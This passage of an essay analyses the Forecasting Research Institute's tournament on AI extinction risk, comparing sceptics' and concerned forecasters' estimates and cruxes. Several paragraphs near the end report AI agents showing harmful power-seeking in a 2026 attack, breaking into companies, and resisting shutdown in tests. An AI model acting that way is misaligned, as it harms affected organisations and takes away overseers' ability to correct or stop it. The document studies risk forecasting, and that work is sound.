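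Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the point that opened the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Lifland and Soares made the same point about Carlsmith's premises.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics apparently expected AI to be better than people at nearly everything for centuries without taking over from them.

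The institute identified four expectations behind the disagreement. The groups differed about how long it will take AI to get *far* beyond human abilities, and about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. These are questions about capability, so the differences are compatible with the second claim. The groups also differed about how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and about how well society will respond. Someone could change their mind about the first two and still be a sceptic because of the others.

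Many sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. A commenter wondered whether they would trust such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. This is fair, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

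The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics could imagine AI doing great harm.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these questions by calculating how much each participant could expect to learn from the answer. In its example, someone puts the risk at 3% and would keep that estimate whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. The question has no value as a crux for this person, however important the attack itself would be.

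A made-up example shows why even a good crux may not bring two people together. A concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and sees a 40% chance that evaluators will report a certain dangerous capability by 2030. The participant would move to 26% after such a report and to 16% without one. (To be consistent, the average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, has to equal the current 20%.) A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of a report at 5%, and would move to 1% after a report and to about 0.07% without one. The gap between them, now about 20 percentage points, would shrink to about 16 without a report but grow to 25 with one, even though the sceptic's estimate would be about eight times as high as before.

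In the real project, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. It was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics' other leading cruxes were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Progress in many other AI capabilities, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, did not seem to be strong cruxes for either group.

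The participants expected that learning about more capable AI in general would change their estimates of catastrophe only a little, and that learning AI could survive without human help would change them more. This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the second claim. But people can be wrong about how they will react, and in 2023 few of the participants could have been imagining the progress made by 2026.

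Some of what the sceptics asked for has since happened. The Hugging Face attack demonstrated harmful power-seeking in an ordinary sense, even if the agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

On the crux about replication, the number of agents is no evidence that they could copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, because OpenAI had launched the copies. The models that resisted shutdown in tests largely stopped resisting once their instructions were clear. How hard the replication criterion is to meet depends a lot on its exact wording. A reader of the institute's full report pointed out that one version, infiltrating secure private computing clusters and operating there in a decentralised way, would be much harder to meet than the others. The events of 2026 come closer to meeting the part about infiltration than the part about continuing to operate.

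The sceptics' published estimates date from 2023, so they can't show whether these events changed anyone's mind. The institute could ask the same people again and compare their answers with the changes they had predicted. If sceptics now accept that AI systems can break into companies and work in large groups, but haven't raised their estimates of harmful power-seeking, then those estimates probably weren't low because sceptics doubted these abilities. If sceptics have raised their estimates, it could still be because the incidents revealed something about the agents' motives.

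It would also be important to ask them before they heard one another's answers. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. If a few respected sceptics became more worried and others followed their lead, ten changes of mind might provide little more evidence about AI than the first two or three.
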